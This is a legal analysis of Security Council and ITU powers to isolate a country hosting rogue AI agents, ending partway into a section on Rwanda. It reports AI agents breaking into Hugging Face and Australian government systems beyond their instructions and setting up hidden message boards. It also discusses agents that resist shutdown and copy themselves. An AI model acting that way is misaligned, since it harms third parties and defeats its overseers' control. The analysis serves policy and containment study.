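# Legal authority under UN Charter Article 41 and the ITU rules to cut off a state's communications

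## What the two treaties are and the case they would be applied to

Nearly every country is a party to the Charter of the United Nations and the Constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and both treaties contain rules on cutting international communications. Article 41 of the Charter lists cutting a state's communications among the measures short of armed force that the UN Security Council may order. Articles 34 and 35 of the ITU Constitution let each member decide for itself to stop particular messages or suspend its service with other countries. The drafters had telegraphs and radio in mind. No court or UN body has yet had to decide whether these rules could also support cutting off a country in which AI systems run beyond anyone's control.

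### The Security Council and the ITU

The Security Council is the UN organ with primary responsibility for international peace and security. Ten of its fifteen members sit for two-year terms. The other five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent. Each permanent member holds a veto, so its negative vote defeats any draft resolution that is not procedural, however many members vote in favour.

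States may lawfully ignore a Security Council recommendation, though it carries political weight. A decision is binding, because in Article 25 of the Charter the UN's members agreed to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. In June 1950 the Council recommended that members help South Korea repel the attack from the North, so a government that sent nothing broke no law. In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council decided that all states must stop importing Iraqi goods, which made it unlawful to keep buying Iraqi oil. Before the Council can order measures like the import ban, it must find that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists.

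The ITU is a UN specialised agency in Geneva. Twenty European states founded it in 1865 to make their telegraph systems work together, and it now has 194 member states. It coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits so that transmitters do not interfere with each other, sets technical standards, and helps poorer countries build networks. It owns no cables and runs no networks, and it cannot order one member to cut off another. Its Constitution sets out what the members have promised each other about keeping international traffic moving, and the exceptions they reserved.

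### What there is to cut

Most of a coastal country's outside traffic goes through undersea cables. These cables carry more than 99 per cent of intercontinental internet traffic, and over 600 were active or planned in early 2025, according to figures from the research firm TeleGeography cited in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). Fibre lines and microwave relays also cross land borders, and a landlocked country needs them to reach a cable station on a neighbour's coast. Satellites link dishes on the ground to the rest of the world, sometimes through an operator based in a third country. A country may also carry transit traffic, which passes through it on the way between two other countries. Egypt lies on the route of most cables between Europe and Asia, so a cut there that included transit traffic would affect many states not involved in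 the dispute.

Isolation means ending all, or nearly all, electronic communication between one country and the rest of the world. Carriers are the companies and agencies that run the communication links. Each link out of the country has one end abroad, so foreign governments and carriers can in principle cut it without the country's help. But if one neighbour keeps a fibre line open, the country can still communicate through it.

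### What AI agents have done so far

An AI agent is a language model that someone has given a goal and the tools to pursue it, such as a web browser, passwords or the ability to run code. Rogue agents are AI systems that act and keep themselves running outside the control of any developer, operator or government. The host state is the country where the computers running them are located, which may not be the country of the company that built them.

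The best-documented episode of agents acting outside their instructions is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents belonged to the US company OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills with some safeguards lowered and controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents had begun leaving each other notes in an internal software store in May. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the store in early July, incidentally wiping the notes, but the agents had a new message board running by 8 July. They reached the internet through flaws in the same service, and on 10 July one of them found Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them. Over the following days, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They were mostly looking for answers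 to their test exercises, and no human had told them to go there.

OpenAI noticed the activity on 19 July, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems, and connected it to Hugging Face a day later. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, then examined the record. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* reports secondhand that they found 1,206 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages, with about 700 joining the attack. OpenAI asked the two groups to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so OpenAI is the only source for the agents' later intrusion into its own research network, which ran to 19 July.

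Borders did not slow any of this down. A month earlier, another OpenAI agent, assigned to research public health spending, had broken into an Australian government statistics service and reached three other government systems. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that Australia complained that OpenAI took almost three months to tell it about the incident, and that the company has since counted dozens of affected third parties.

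Even so, the July agents were not fully rogue. They depended on test runs that OpenAI could end, and once its staff understood what was happening, they began ending them. Nobody had to consider cutting off a country's communications. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Washington think tank CNAS, makes a similar distinction in his report *Sovereign Agents*. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, Hayum calls that summer's agents "persistent" and reserves "sovereign" for agents that pursue their own survival indefinitely and could obtain their own computing power, copy themselves across networks and resist shutdown. An agent might become sovereign because someone asked it to survive, because its task never finishes, or because it concludes that continuing to exist is the best way to do its job. Hayum cites Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, whose developers claimed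 to have built an AI that could support itself financially and reproduce without people. He concedes that agents could do little of this at the time, but argues that they have advanced considerably since.

Loris Degioanni, the founder of the security company Sysdig, disputes the idea of software escaping control. He told Live Science that an agent's autonomy always starts from something a person gives it, such as a task, a password or a tool. That fairly describes what happened in July. It is less reassuring if an agent has already copied itself onto machines its developer cannot reach, because taking the password back may then change nothing.

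No state is publicly known to have sheltered rogue agents. News reports to late November 2026 do not appear to describe a case, but this is thin evidence because a government that sheltered them would have every reason to hide it. People also suspect AI before there is proof. When outages hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and JPMorgan Chase that November, the US homeland security secretary told a broadcaster that a contact of his suspected superintelligence. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports more ordinary explanations: a network-capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug. A government that wants to isolate another country would first have to show that the agents exist and are running there.

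### Why anyone would consider isolation

Agents that spread over the internet need a connection to do so, and copies in different places need a channel to work together. The idea is that cutting off communications would keep the agents where they are while people deal with them.

Two RAND publications examine this kind of emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue agents. Vermeer's paper, published in November 2025, considers three technical options for a quick, unilateral US response to an AI that threatens catastrophe and has spread, or soon will spread, across the world.

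The most violent option is to explode nuclear warheads in space so that the electromagnetic pulse wrecks electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates, as a rough illustration, that covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 detonations. Ordinary buildings might shield much of the equipment, and other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for a first strike. Another option is to release specialised AI programs that would displace the rogue AI from its computers or find and destroy it. He considers this somewhat more promising but speculative, because a program capable of defeating the rogue AI might itself escape control.

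That leaves a global internet shutdown, which bears most directly on isolation. Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** Networks announce to each other which internet addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Many of these companies are outside the United States, however, and a capable AI might set up routes of its own through smaller networks.
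- **Names.** Thirteen root servers, run by twelve organisations, sit at the top of the system that turns website names into numeric addresses. Nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day after a shutdown, and software can use the numeric addresses directly.
- **Physical links.** Engineers could disconnect the exchange points where networks meet and the stations where undersea cables come ashore. Disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Vermeer considers a complete physical disconnection impossible in any useful time, given the satellites, private cables and direct links between companies that would remain.

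He concludes that the existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide. He says countries should plan and coordinate before a crisis, because one state acting alone at short notice would probably achieve too little, but that prevention matters more than any of these measures. He adds that a shutdown only contains an AI, which would keep running on the machines it holds, and people would have to remove it without the internet.

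Vermeer's paper does not settle how much of this carries over to isolating one country, because he deliberately left out localised measures, such as splitting off part of a network or cutting power to data centres. He does note that if the US government forced only the US-based backbone companies to withdraw their routes, this might isolate the United States from everyone else, and that disabling exchanges and cable stations could cut some regions off entirely. A single country also has far fewer links than the world does, and everyone outside it keeps a working internet. But a satellite dish or a line across a friendly border might be all the agents need.

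The harder objection is that isolation can only help while the agents are still mostly in one place. According to IBTimes UK, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines. Others in the industry may well doubt this forecast, but if agents did spread like that, there would be no single country to cut off. The company that ran the July agents did not notice their activity at Hugging Face for days, and a similar delay could use up the time in which isolation might work.

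### Three questions and four cases

The legal problem divides into questions that people easily run together.

The case raises three legal questions. The first is whether the Council may order isolation, which depends on the powers the Charter gives it and on any limits that protect the people who would lose their connections. The second is whether states must obey. An order reaches governments first, but carriers, many of them private companies, would do the cutting. The third is whether states may act without an order. If the Council does nothing, or only recommends isolation, a government that wants to cut its links needs some other legal ground or must show that it has broken no obligation. The answers can differ, since the Council might have full power to order isolation but never manage to use it, while a state with no order to obey might still be free to close its own end of a cable.

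They also depend on who the host state is and what it wants. Four cases cover the main possibilities. In each, the agents run mostly on computers in one country and are doing serious harm in others, and nobody has managed to shut them down at the source.

**In Case A, the host government asks for help.** It wants to stop the agents but cannot, perhaps because they have taken over data centres that its engineers can no longer get into. It asks other states to cut its communications links until someone can stop the agents.

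In **Case B**, the host government refuses, and no permanent member is willing to veto a resolution on its behalf. The government may deny that the agents exist, earn money from them, or fear losing its communications more than it fears the agents.

**Case C: the host refuses and a permanent member protects it.** The facts in the host state may be exactly those of case B, but a permanent member of the Security Council that is the host's ally, creditor or arms supplier can veto any order.

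**Case D: the host is a permanent member.** It can veto an order against itself. This case could plausibly arise, since the agents of July 2026 came from an American company and much of the world's large-scale AI computing is in the United States and China. Cutting off such a country would also do damage far beyond its borders. Vermeer cites an estimate that in 2016 between 50 and 70 per cent of all internet traffic passed through data centres in a single county in Virginia.

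## What Article 41 lets the Security Council interrupt

Under Article 41, the Security Council "may decide" which measures "not involving the use of armed force" will give effect to its decisions, and may "call upon" UN members to apply them. These measures may include the "complete or partial interruption" of trade and other economic ties, of transport by rail, sea and air, and of post, telegraph, radio and "other means of communication". They may also include breaking off diplomatic relations. The Council can use this power only after it has made one of the findings in Article 39, such as that a threat to the peace exists.

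### How the wording came about

Article 16 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, contained an earlier version of the idea. If a League member went to war in breach of the Covenant, the others promised to cut off all trade and financial relations with it at once and to prevent all "financial, commercial or personal intercourse" between its nationals and everyone else's. The Covenant did not mention telegraphs or radio, although a ban on personal intercourse would presumably have covered telegrams. The duty was written as automatic and total, but in practice each government judged for itself whether it had arisen, and the League's Council had no power to impose binding enforcement measures, as Wood and Sthoeger point out in *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* (2022).

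In 1944 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China drafted proposals for the UN at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington. They replaced the League's automatic duty with a power for the Security Council to choose measures and call on members to apply them. Their draft included the list of communications, from rail to radio, ending with "other means of communication". In 1945 delegates at the San Francisco conference kept that list and moved economic relations into the same phrase, so that the Council could partly interrupt trade. The earlier draft had provided only for severing it.

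The Charter differs from the League of Nations Covenant in two ways that matter for rogue agents. Article 16 of the Covenant applied only when a member went to war, and it then required a total break in relations. Under the Charter, a threat to the peace is enough, and the Council can choose how much to cut, if anything.

### How firm an order, and how wide a cut

The words "may decide" in Article 41 allow the Council to act but do not require it to. A state harmed by the agents therefore has no right to demand isolation, however serious the harm.

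"Call upon" is more awkward, because in Council documents these words normally introduce a request. Wood and Sthoeger note that the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has accepted that the Council can also use them in a binding decision. In 1966 the Council used them to authorise force. So the phrase does not limit the Council to making requests under Article 41, but states could dispute whether a resolution that relied on it alone was binding. To make isolation compulsory, the Council would do better to write that it "decides" that all states "shall" interrupt communications with the host.

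A "complete or partial" interruption could isolate a state fully or affect only the network addresses of certain data centres. It could also stop data traffic but leave telephone calls, or apply only to certain users. The United Nations repertory of Council practice records a measure of this last kind from 1999, when the Council grounded only aircraft that the Taliban owned, leased or operated. The committee supervising the ban could approve humanitarian flights and flights for the pilgrimage to Mecca.

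Rogue agents would make partial measures harder to design than a flight ban. An aircraft has an owner and a registration number, whereas an agent that has broken into a hospital's computers sends its traffic from the hospital's address. Any channel left open for the hospital might also carry the agent's messages. Article 41 does not require the Council to start with the narrower measure, though separate legal limits arise from the effect on the population. The article also sets no time limit. Wood and Sthoeger list several measures that the Council made indefinite or permanent, and they find nothing in the Charter that prohibits this.

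### Whether a 1945 text covers the internet

A lawyer can bring the internet under Article 41 by showing either that it falls within the listed words or that it need not, because the list only gives examples.

The means of communication listed in Article 41 cover much of modern telecommunications. Satellite links and microwave relays use radio, so the article covers them literally. Undersea fibre does much the same job as the telegraph cables of 1945, which also carried coded signals along the seabed. Even if fibre does not count as a telegraph, it falls under "other means of communication". Lawyers often read general words at the end of a list as limited to things of the same kind as the items before them, but that would hardly exclude the internet. Trains, ships, letters and radio have little in common except that they carry people, goods or messages from one place to another, and the internet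 also carries messages.

A more general objection is that the drafters could not have agreed to something they could not imagine. The International Court of Justice addressed a similar point in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, holding that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapon a state uses. In *Applying Chapters VI and VII of the Charter of the United Nations*, De Souza Dias (2021) tentatively extends this reasoning to the rest of the Charter and to digital networks. She reports wide agreement among governments that the whole Charter applies to these technologies, though some of them doubt whether other rules, such as the duty to respect another state's sovereignty, apply online in the usual way. The communications clause is an easier case than most of the Charter because its drafters left room for means they had not named.

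Article 41 does not specify whose communications the Council may interrupt, whereas the Covenant explicitly cut contact between the offending state's nationals and those of other states. Since UN members apply the measures, and each member controls its own end of a link, the natural reading is that the clause covers links between the target and the outside world. The wording fits less well with switching off a network that connects two cities inside the host state, so for that measure it matters that Article 41's list is open-ended.

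Article 41's list of measures begins with "may include". The leading decision on those words came from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the Council set up in 1993. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial there for war crimes, argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal. His lawyers said that Article 41 mentions economic and political measures and that nothing in it suggests a criminal court. The tribunal's Appeals Chamber rejected this argument in October 1995. It held, in paragraph 35 of its decision, that the listed measures are just examples and that the article requires only that any other measure not involve force.

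The later conduct of states and the Council supports the decision, which matters because the judges were ruling on the legality of their own court and had every reason to uphold it. According to Wood and Sthoeger, one or two Council members questioned the power when the Council created the Yugoslav tribunal and a similar one for Rwanda, but they voted in favour, and states have not challenged the legality of either since. The Council has also continued to use Article 41 for measures the drafters did not list. In 2007, for instance, it brought into force an agreement to set up a court for Lebanon, after the Lebanese prime minister reported that his country's parliament could not ratify it.

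The Lebanese example is useful for Case A, where the host government asks for help, because it suggests that an Article 41 measure need not punish or pressure anyone, and that a government can ask the Council to impose what it cannot manage itself. This answers the possible objection that states usually think of sanctions as a way to change a government's mind, while isolation would be meant to contain software that has no government behind it. The criminal tribunals were not instruments of pressure on a government in the usual sense either.

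The open list also covers measures that do not cut communications. The Council could require states to make cloud companies close the accounts the agents use to rent computing power, or to have known security holes repaired before the agents use them. De Souza Dias includes emergency shutdown systems and safeguards that keep a human in control among the technical measures that might suit a threat involving digital technology. The Council could presumably order the host to install such a shutdown system in its data centres.

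Tadić also argued that the tribunal was a poor way to restore peace. The Appeals Chamber answered that Article 39 "leaves the choice of means and their evaluation to the Security Council", and added that judges should not decide whether a measure was lawful by its results. The Rwanda tribunal later went further and held that courts could not review such choices at all, because they depend on political and social factors that judges cannot weigh. Isolation might well fail, since Vermeer's analysis of a global internet shutdown suggests that some links would survive any attempt to cut them all. Under the reasoning in *Tadić*, such doubts are a reason to vote against isolation but do not make it unlawful.

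### The Tallinn experts' view

The most direct expert support comes from the first edition of the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013), which a group of lawyers wrote at the invitation of NATO CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. Under Rule 18, once the Council has found a threat to the peace, it may authorise measures without force, "including cyber operations", and may decide on forceful ones if it considers those inadequate. In their commentary, the experts concluded that Article 41's communications clause confirms the Council's power to order a complete or partial interruption of cyber communications with a state or a non-state actor.

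They recorded no dissent on this point, which is some evidence that they agreed, because they did record disagreements elsewhere. On the neighbouring rule about self-defence, for example, they disagreed about what the Council must do to end a state's right to defend itself. In Rule 18, they left open whether international law restricts what the Council may authorise, beyond the few rules that no state may ever set aside.

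The second edition, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, replaced the first in 2017. It kept the original rules with some changes and renumbered the rule on the Security Council as Rule 76. Both groups of experts unanimously held that existing international law applies to cyber operations.

Neither edition is law. Defense Daily reported that a speaker at one of the second edition's launch events stressed that only states can give binding guidance on how international law applies. All the legal experts behind the first edition worked for institutions in Western countries, so their lack of dissent does not show what Chinese or Russian lawyers would think. The organisers consulted 50 states for the second edition, which makes it more representative, but this does not mean that those states agreed with it.

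Governments' published positions tend to address what the Security Council may respond to, rather than how it may respond. In one national position in the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of government documents, the government accepts that the Council may use its enforcement powers over cyber activities that endanger peace. Accepting this does not necessarily mean accepting that the Council may cut internet links in response, though the wording of Article 41 makes that a short step.

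### Where Article 41 ends and Article 42 begins

Article 41 covers only measures "not involving the use of armed force." Under Article 42, the Council may take action "by air, sea, or land forces" if measures without force would be inadequate or have proved to be so. Article 42 lists blockade as an example, although a blockade also interrupts communication by sea. Governments apply an Article 41 measure when they forbid their own ships to sail to a port, but the Council needs Article 42 to have warships turn back other countries' ships. Both measures may leave the port equally empty, so the boundary seems to depend much more on how states interrupt communication than on how completely they do so.

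A member state could tell the carriers on its territory to end their service to the host state. The carriers would stop exchanging internet routes with the host's networks, switch off the equipment at their own end of the cables, and refuse to relay satellite traffic. Nobody would enter the host state or damage anything in it. This is very close to what the drafters listed, and Article 41 covers it even if the consequences are grave, since the article lists complete interruption as an example.

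The answer is the same when a neighbour refuses transit to a landlocked host, because the neighbour acts only on its own territory. In practice, cutting off the host is difficult if another neighbour ignores the Council and keeps a fibre line open. The Council can order sanctions against that neighbour under Article 41, but sending troops to seize its telephone exchange would fall under Article 42. Cutting off the host is even harder when it is also a transit country, because the resolution would have to exempt the transit traffic or cut that off too.

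If **a navy cuts a cable** off the host's coast because the government at the other end will not disconnect it, the act looks much more like the blockade in Article 42 than the interruption in Article 41. A warship belongs to a state's sea forces, and here it destroys property to impose the Council's will on states that resist. One could still argue that this involves no armed force, since no one fires a shot or gets hurt. A Council that wanted navies to cut cables should authorise force expressly. Article 41 would probably be enough if the cable's owner, on its own government's instructions, sent its own repair ship to disconnect a section.

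The hardest example is **a cyber operation that disables routers inside the host**, the machines that pass traffic between networks. Many lawyers would ask whether its scale and effects resemble those of a conventional military attack. *Use of force*, a page in CCDCOE's online cyber law guide, quotes Australia's 2020 version of this test. Australia looks at whether an operation could reasonably be expected to cause serious or extensive harm, such as deaths, injuries, or damage to the target state's objects, critical infrastructure or functioning.

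Under that test, a reversible command that made the host's border routers drop foreign traffic for a few days would probably not count as force. An operation that permanently wrecked the routers and left hospitals and power stations without working controls probably would. Many cases between these are uncertain. For example, a long national outage could count as damage to the state's "functioning" under Australia's wording even if it destroyed no machines.

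Foreign carriers could cause the same outage as a cyber operation by withholding service, and that would plainly fall under Article 41. But the carriers would be refusing to provide something, while the cyber operation interferes with machines on another state's territory. A state therefore should not assume that an order that says only to "interrupt communications" allows it to hack the host's equipment. Rule 18 of the Tallinn Manual supports a Council power to authorise such operations even without force, but the resolution would need to do so clearly. In Case A the host could consent, and Australia accepts that a territorial state's consent makes even the use of force lawful.

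The Security Council can use its powers under Articles 41 and 42 in a single resolution, and it does not always name the article it is using. The Tallinn experts noted that it does not have to try measures without force before it authorises force. It often authorises "all necessary measures", which in the experts' view covers both cyber operations and physical attacks on computer systems, within the purpose of the resolution. The distinction between the articles matters more to a state that receives the order, because an order to cut its links with the host does not by itself permit it to send a warship.

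### A demand to the host first

Cutting off the host state's communications affects everyone in it, even though the agents may be running in only a few buildings. Article 40 lets the Council first seek measures limited to those buildings. Before it decides on measures under Articles 41 or 42, it may call on "the parties concerned" to comply with provisional measures to stop the situation getting worse. These provisional measures do not prejudice the parties' rights or claims, and the Council must take account of any failure to comply.

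In Case B, where the host refuses to act and no permanent member protects it, a resolution could name the data centres and demand that the host disconnect and shut them down by a set hour. It could also require the host to preserve the machines' records and let foreign engineers check that the shutdown had worked. The host could comply without admitting that the agents exist or that it is to blame for them, because Article 40 protects its position on both. If it complied and the agents stopped, isolating the country would be unnecessary. If it refused, isolation could help enforce the Council's demand, which fits the opening of Article 41, where measures are meant to give effect to the Council's decisions.

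There is some doubt about whether provisional measures are binding, because Article 40 uses the weak phrase "call upon" and Article 39 mentions decisions under Articles 41 and 42 but not under Article 40. The Appeals Chamber in *Tadić* declined to settle the matter. Wood and Sthoeger think that practice has largely settled it, and their examples are persuasive. In 1948 the Council ordered a ceasefire in Palestine under Article 40 and later reminded the parties that they were obliged to observe it. In July 2006 it demanded under Article 40 that Iran suspend parts of its nuclear programme, and wrote that it was acting to make the suspension mandatory. Even if provisional measures are not binding, the Council could make the same demand under Article 41.

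The Iranian demand is the closest model for a demand about data centres. In both cases, the Council tells a government to stop a technical activity at known sites while the Council considers what to do next. Iran did not comply, and that December the Council recorded the failure and imposed measures under Article 41. But almost five months passed between the two resolutions, and agents that can copy themselves might need only hours to spread.

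The Charter does not require such a delay. The delegates at San Francisco approved Article 40 on the understanding that the Council need not follow any fixed order and could apply enforcement measures immediately. In 1948 the Council gave the parties in Jerusalem 24 hours to stop fighting. It has also combined provisional demands and sanctions in the same resolution.

A provisional measure also has to be temporary. The Appeals Chamber described measures under Article 40 as a "holding operation". An order to keep a data centre switched off while engineers examine it fits that description, but an order to destroy the machines or permanently delete the models on them does not, so the Council would do better to base such an order on Article 41. In Case A a demand would achieve little, because the host already wants to shut the data centres down but cannot get into them.

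The main argument against making a demand first is that agents that can read the news could learn of the deadline and copy themselves abroad before it expired. During the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents had a new message board running within days of losing their old one, even though no one had announced the loss in advance. Any resolution making a demand would therefore probably also need to order an immediate interruption of traffic to and from the named data centres, and delay isolating the whole country until the deadline passed.

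## When the Council has ordered or refused to order a cut in communications

The Security Council has stopped many countries' trade and flights, but it appears never to have ordered states to cut a whole country's post, telephone or internet links. The clearest attempt came in March 1970, over Southern Rhodesia. Nine of the Council's fifteen members voted for a draft that would have cut the territory's communications and nearly all its other ties with the outside world, but Britain and the United States vetoed it.

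### Sanctions on Southern Rhodesia before 1970

Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was a British colony that largely governed itself. In November 1965 its white minority government, led by Ian Smith, declared independence without Britain's consent, and no country recognised the new state. The Council first asked states to withhold recognition and break off economic relations. In December 1966 it found a threat to the peace and imposed the UN's first mandatory sanctions, on selected goods such as oil, arms and tobacco. Resolution 253 of May 1968 extended them to almost all trade and to air links.

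Resolution 253 exempted publications and news material from the trade ban. It also requested that states take all possible further action under Article 41, without excluding any measure in that article. Because Article 41 lists the interruption of post, telegraph and radio, the Council in effect invited states to cut those links, though any state could lawfully decline. Poland's representative later told the Council that his country had no relations with the regime, including postal and telegraphic communications.

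South Africa and Portugal, which ruled neighbouring Mozambique, badly weakened the sanctions by continuing to trade with the regime. The *Report of the Security Council* (1970) summarises a complaint by Zambia's minister that Smith was claiming 13 per cent growth in national product for 1969. In November 1969 the General Assembly, in which all UN members sit, called for wider sanctions that would include every measure in Article 41, and for sanctions on South Africa and Portugal. The Assembly could not impose these sanctions itself.

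### The draft that would have cut the links

On 2 March 1970 Smith's government proclaimed a republic. Britain asked for an urgent meeting of the Council and proposed a short resolution whose main point was that no state should recognise the new republic. The Organization of African Unity, an association of African governments, wanted much more, and on its instructions Zambia's minister asked for all states to sever their relations with the regime, including transport, post, telegraph and radio links.

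Burundi, Nepal, Sierra Leone, Syria and Zambia put these demands into draft resolution S/9696. Paragraph 6 would have required all states to immediately sever their diplomatic, economic, military and other relations with the regime, including "postal, telegraphic and wireless communications and other means of communication". This is almost the wording of Article 41, which has "radio" instead of "wireless". An earlier draft in UN records, from 1969, contains a nearly identical clause, with "telephonic" in place of "telegraphic", but the Council never adopted it.

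The sponsors clearly meant paragraph 6 to bind, since it began with "Decides" and used "shall", and the draft invoked the Council's enforcement powers. Its scope is less clear. Read literally, it covered relations with the regime rather than all contact with the territory, so a lawyer might have argued that private letters to people in Southern Rhodesia could still go through. But the regime controlled the public post and telephone services, and foreign post offices could hardly have exchanged mail or calls with Southern Rhodesia without dealing with it. The Hindu reported at the time that the draft would have required governments to isolate Rhodesia completely.

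The draft contained other demands that were at least as hard for Britain to accept. Paragraph 5 condemned Britain's persistent refusal to use force against Smith. Paragraph 9, as tabled, would have applied both the 1968 sanctions and the new ones to South Africa and Portugal. Read literally, this would have meant cutting post and telegraph links with Portugal, a founding member of NATO, for helping Southern Rhodesia evade sanctions.

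The Council voted on 17 March. Nine members voted for the draft, the minimum needed to pass a resolution, but Britain and the United States vetoed it. It was the first American veto and the fourth British one. Four members, including France, abstained. The Soviet Union voted in favour, as did China, whose seat the government in Taiwan then held.

The nine members who voted for the draft were willing to accept the communications paragraph as part of it. The vote does not show how many would have supported a cut in communications by itself, because a government could support or oppose the draft mainly for its condemnation of Britain.

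### Why Britain and the United States objected

The American ambassador, Charles Yost, explained his government's position again when the Council met the next day. According to the meeting record, the UN Security Council's *Fifteen Hundred and Thirty-Fifth Meeting* (1970), he said that asking Britain to overthrow Smith by force was improper, because the UN should not recommend starting a war, and futile, because everyone knew Britain would not fight one.

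He gave separate reasons for opposing a cut in communications. He said that even if a cut were possible, the United States would not want to deprive all the inhabitants, black and white, foreigners and nationals, of the "free flow of information from outside". He thought the regime might like nothing better than help in lowering an "iron curtain" around its people, and that the measure would be "totally ineffective" in changing its policies.

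These are policy objections. Yost did not deny that Article 41 gave the Council power to cut communications. He said that the UN's powers were not unlimited, but he was arguing that members should not demand more of the organisation than it could deliver. The French representative had legal reservations about describing the situation as a threat to peace and about the emphasis on the Council's enforcement powers, but he did not mention post or telegraph either.

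Britain's ambassador, Lord Caradon, asked the Council on 6 March to concentrate on denying the new republic recognition. On 18 March he repeated that Britain would not condone violence or force, and he too said nothing about communications. Zambia's minister seems to have understood the British objections in much the same way, because when he urged Caradon to support a compromise text, he pointed out that it mentioned neither force nor a blockade of South Africa.

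Alliance politics may also have influenced the American vote. Britain's veto was enough to defeat the draft, so the United States could have abstained and kept its record of never having cast a veto. The Hindu suggested that the Nixon administration felt it had to give Britain more positive support. That makes the veto weaker evidence of a settled American view on communications than it first appears, although Yost made a point of defending that view afterwards.

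Some of his arguments would work better than others against isolating a country because of rogue agents. His concern for the inhabitants applies with more force today, since people now rely on the same networks for news, wages and medical care. His doubt that a cut would change the regime's behaviour matters less, since the aim would be to contain the agents whatever the host government decided. His idea that a repressive government might welcome isolation still has some force in case B, where the host refuses to act, because such a government could blame the outside world for a blackout that also silenced its critics.

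Southern Rhodesia does not fit neatly into any of the four cases. It was still legally British territory, and Britain had asked the Council to act because it could not, or would not, regain control itself. That resembles case A, where the host government asks for help. But Britain was also a permanent member, so even after asking for help it could veto any measure it thought went too far, including one that most other members preferred, as a host could in case D.

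### What the Council ordered instead

Finland drafted the compromise, and the Council adopted it on 18 March as resolution 277. Fourteen members voted for it. Spain abstained, mainly because it thought the text diluted Britain's responsibility.

Resolution 277 required UN members to sever diplomatic, consular, trade, military "and other relations" with the regime and to interrupt means of transport to and from Southern Rhodesia. It kept all the earlier sanctions in force but omitted the long list of communications in paragraph 6 of the vetoed draft. It is hard to defend reading "other relations" to include telephone communications, even though the vetoed draft had treated communications as one kind of relation with the regime. The sponsors had just lost a text that named post and telegraph, and the United States repeated its objection to cutting communications minutes before it voted for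 the new one.

Even the transport measure made some members uneasy. Yost had serious doubts about a complete ban on surface transport and said he would have abstained on that paragraph if the Council had voted on it separately. The president of the Council treated his comment as a reservation for the record. Caradon read the ban as covering only road and rail, since resolution 253 already dealt with flights. Both men insisted that the humanitarian exceptions of 1968 still applied.

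The United States was worried partly about Zambia, a landlocked country whose trade had long depended on routes through Southern Rhodesia. The same problem would arise today if the host state carried its neighbours' internet traffic. Resolution 277 asked for help for Zambia, but the Soviet Union said it would not consider itself bound by that paragraph, because in its view the countries responsible for the regime's survival should pay. In October 1969, according to the UN Security Council's annual report, Portugal had claimed further losses of more than £11 million for Mozambique and asked for consultations on compensation under Article 50 of the Charter. That article lets a state with special economic problems caused by enforcement measures consult the Council, but it does not guarantee compensation.

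The Council widened the Rhodesian sanctions again in 1976 to cover insurance and trade names, and lifted them in December 1979. It never required states to cut postal or telephone links. A failed draft cannot establish that the Council has the power to order such a cut, but the debate shows that nine governments thought the communications clause suitable for use against a whole territory. The ambassador who argued most directly against using it that way relied on the consequences of doing so.

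### Flight bans, and the services the Council left running

Article 41 lists air traffic alongside post and telegraph, and the Council has been far more willing to stop flights than to cut those services. In March 1992, through resolution 748, it ordered all states to refuse permission to aircraft flying to or from Libya. It wanted Libya to hand over two men suspected of bombing an American airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie in 1988. A committee of Council members could approve individual flights for significant humanitarian need. The ban took effect that April and lasted until Libya surrendered the suspects in 1999, although some African governments had stopped respecting it by then.

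The Libyan ban shows that the Council will close one means of communication to an entire country for years, and that it need not first show that each passenger has done something wrong. The ban is a less useful guide to handling exceptions to an internet cut. A committee can consider a request to fly a patient to hospital, but it cannot review billions of messages a day one by one, so the exceptions would have to be general rules that carriers could apply automatically.

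The ban on Libya did not cover telephones or post. The Council was more explicit about the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, then made up of Serbia and Montenegro. In April 1993, while Serb forces were besieging towns in Bosnia, resolution 820 prohibited almost all services to businesses in the country, with a few named exceptions that included telecommunications and postal services.

This is probably the best evidence that the Council has thought about communications. While imposing some of the harshest sanctions it had ever ordered, it considered services as a category and chose to leave the telephones working. That choice does not limit what the Council may do in another case, but a government that proposed cutting off a state's communications would be asking for a measure the Council deliberately left out of a sweeping embargo during a war in Europe.

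### The radio station in Rwanda

The proposal in Rwanda was much narrower because it targeted only one broadcaster. During the 1994 genocide, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) urged its listeners to kill Tutsi and sometimes gave out names and hiding places. Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the UN force in the country, wanted someone to jam the station by transmitting on the same frequency so that listeners would hear only noise.

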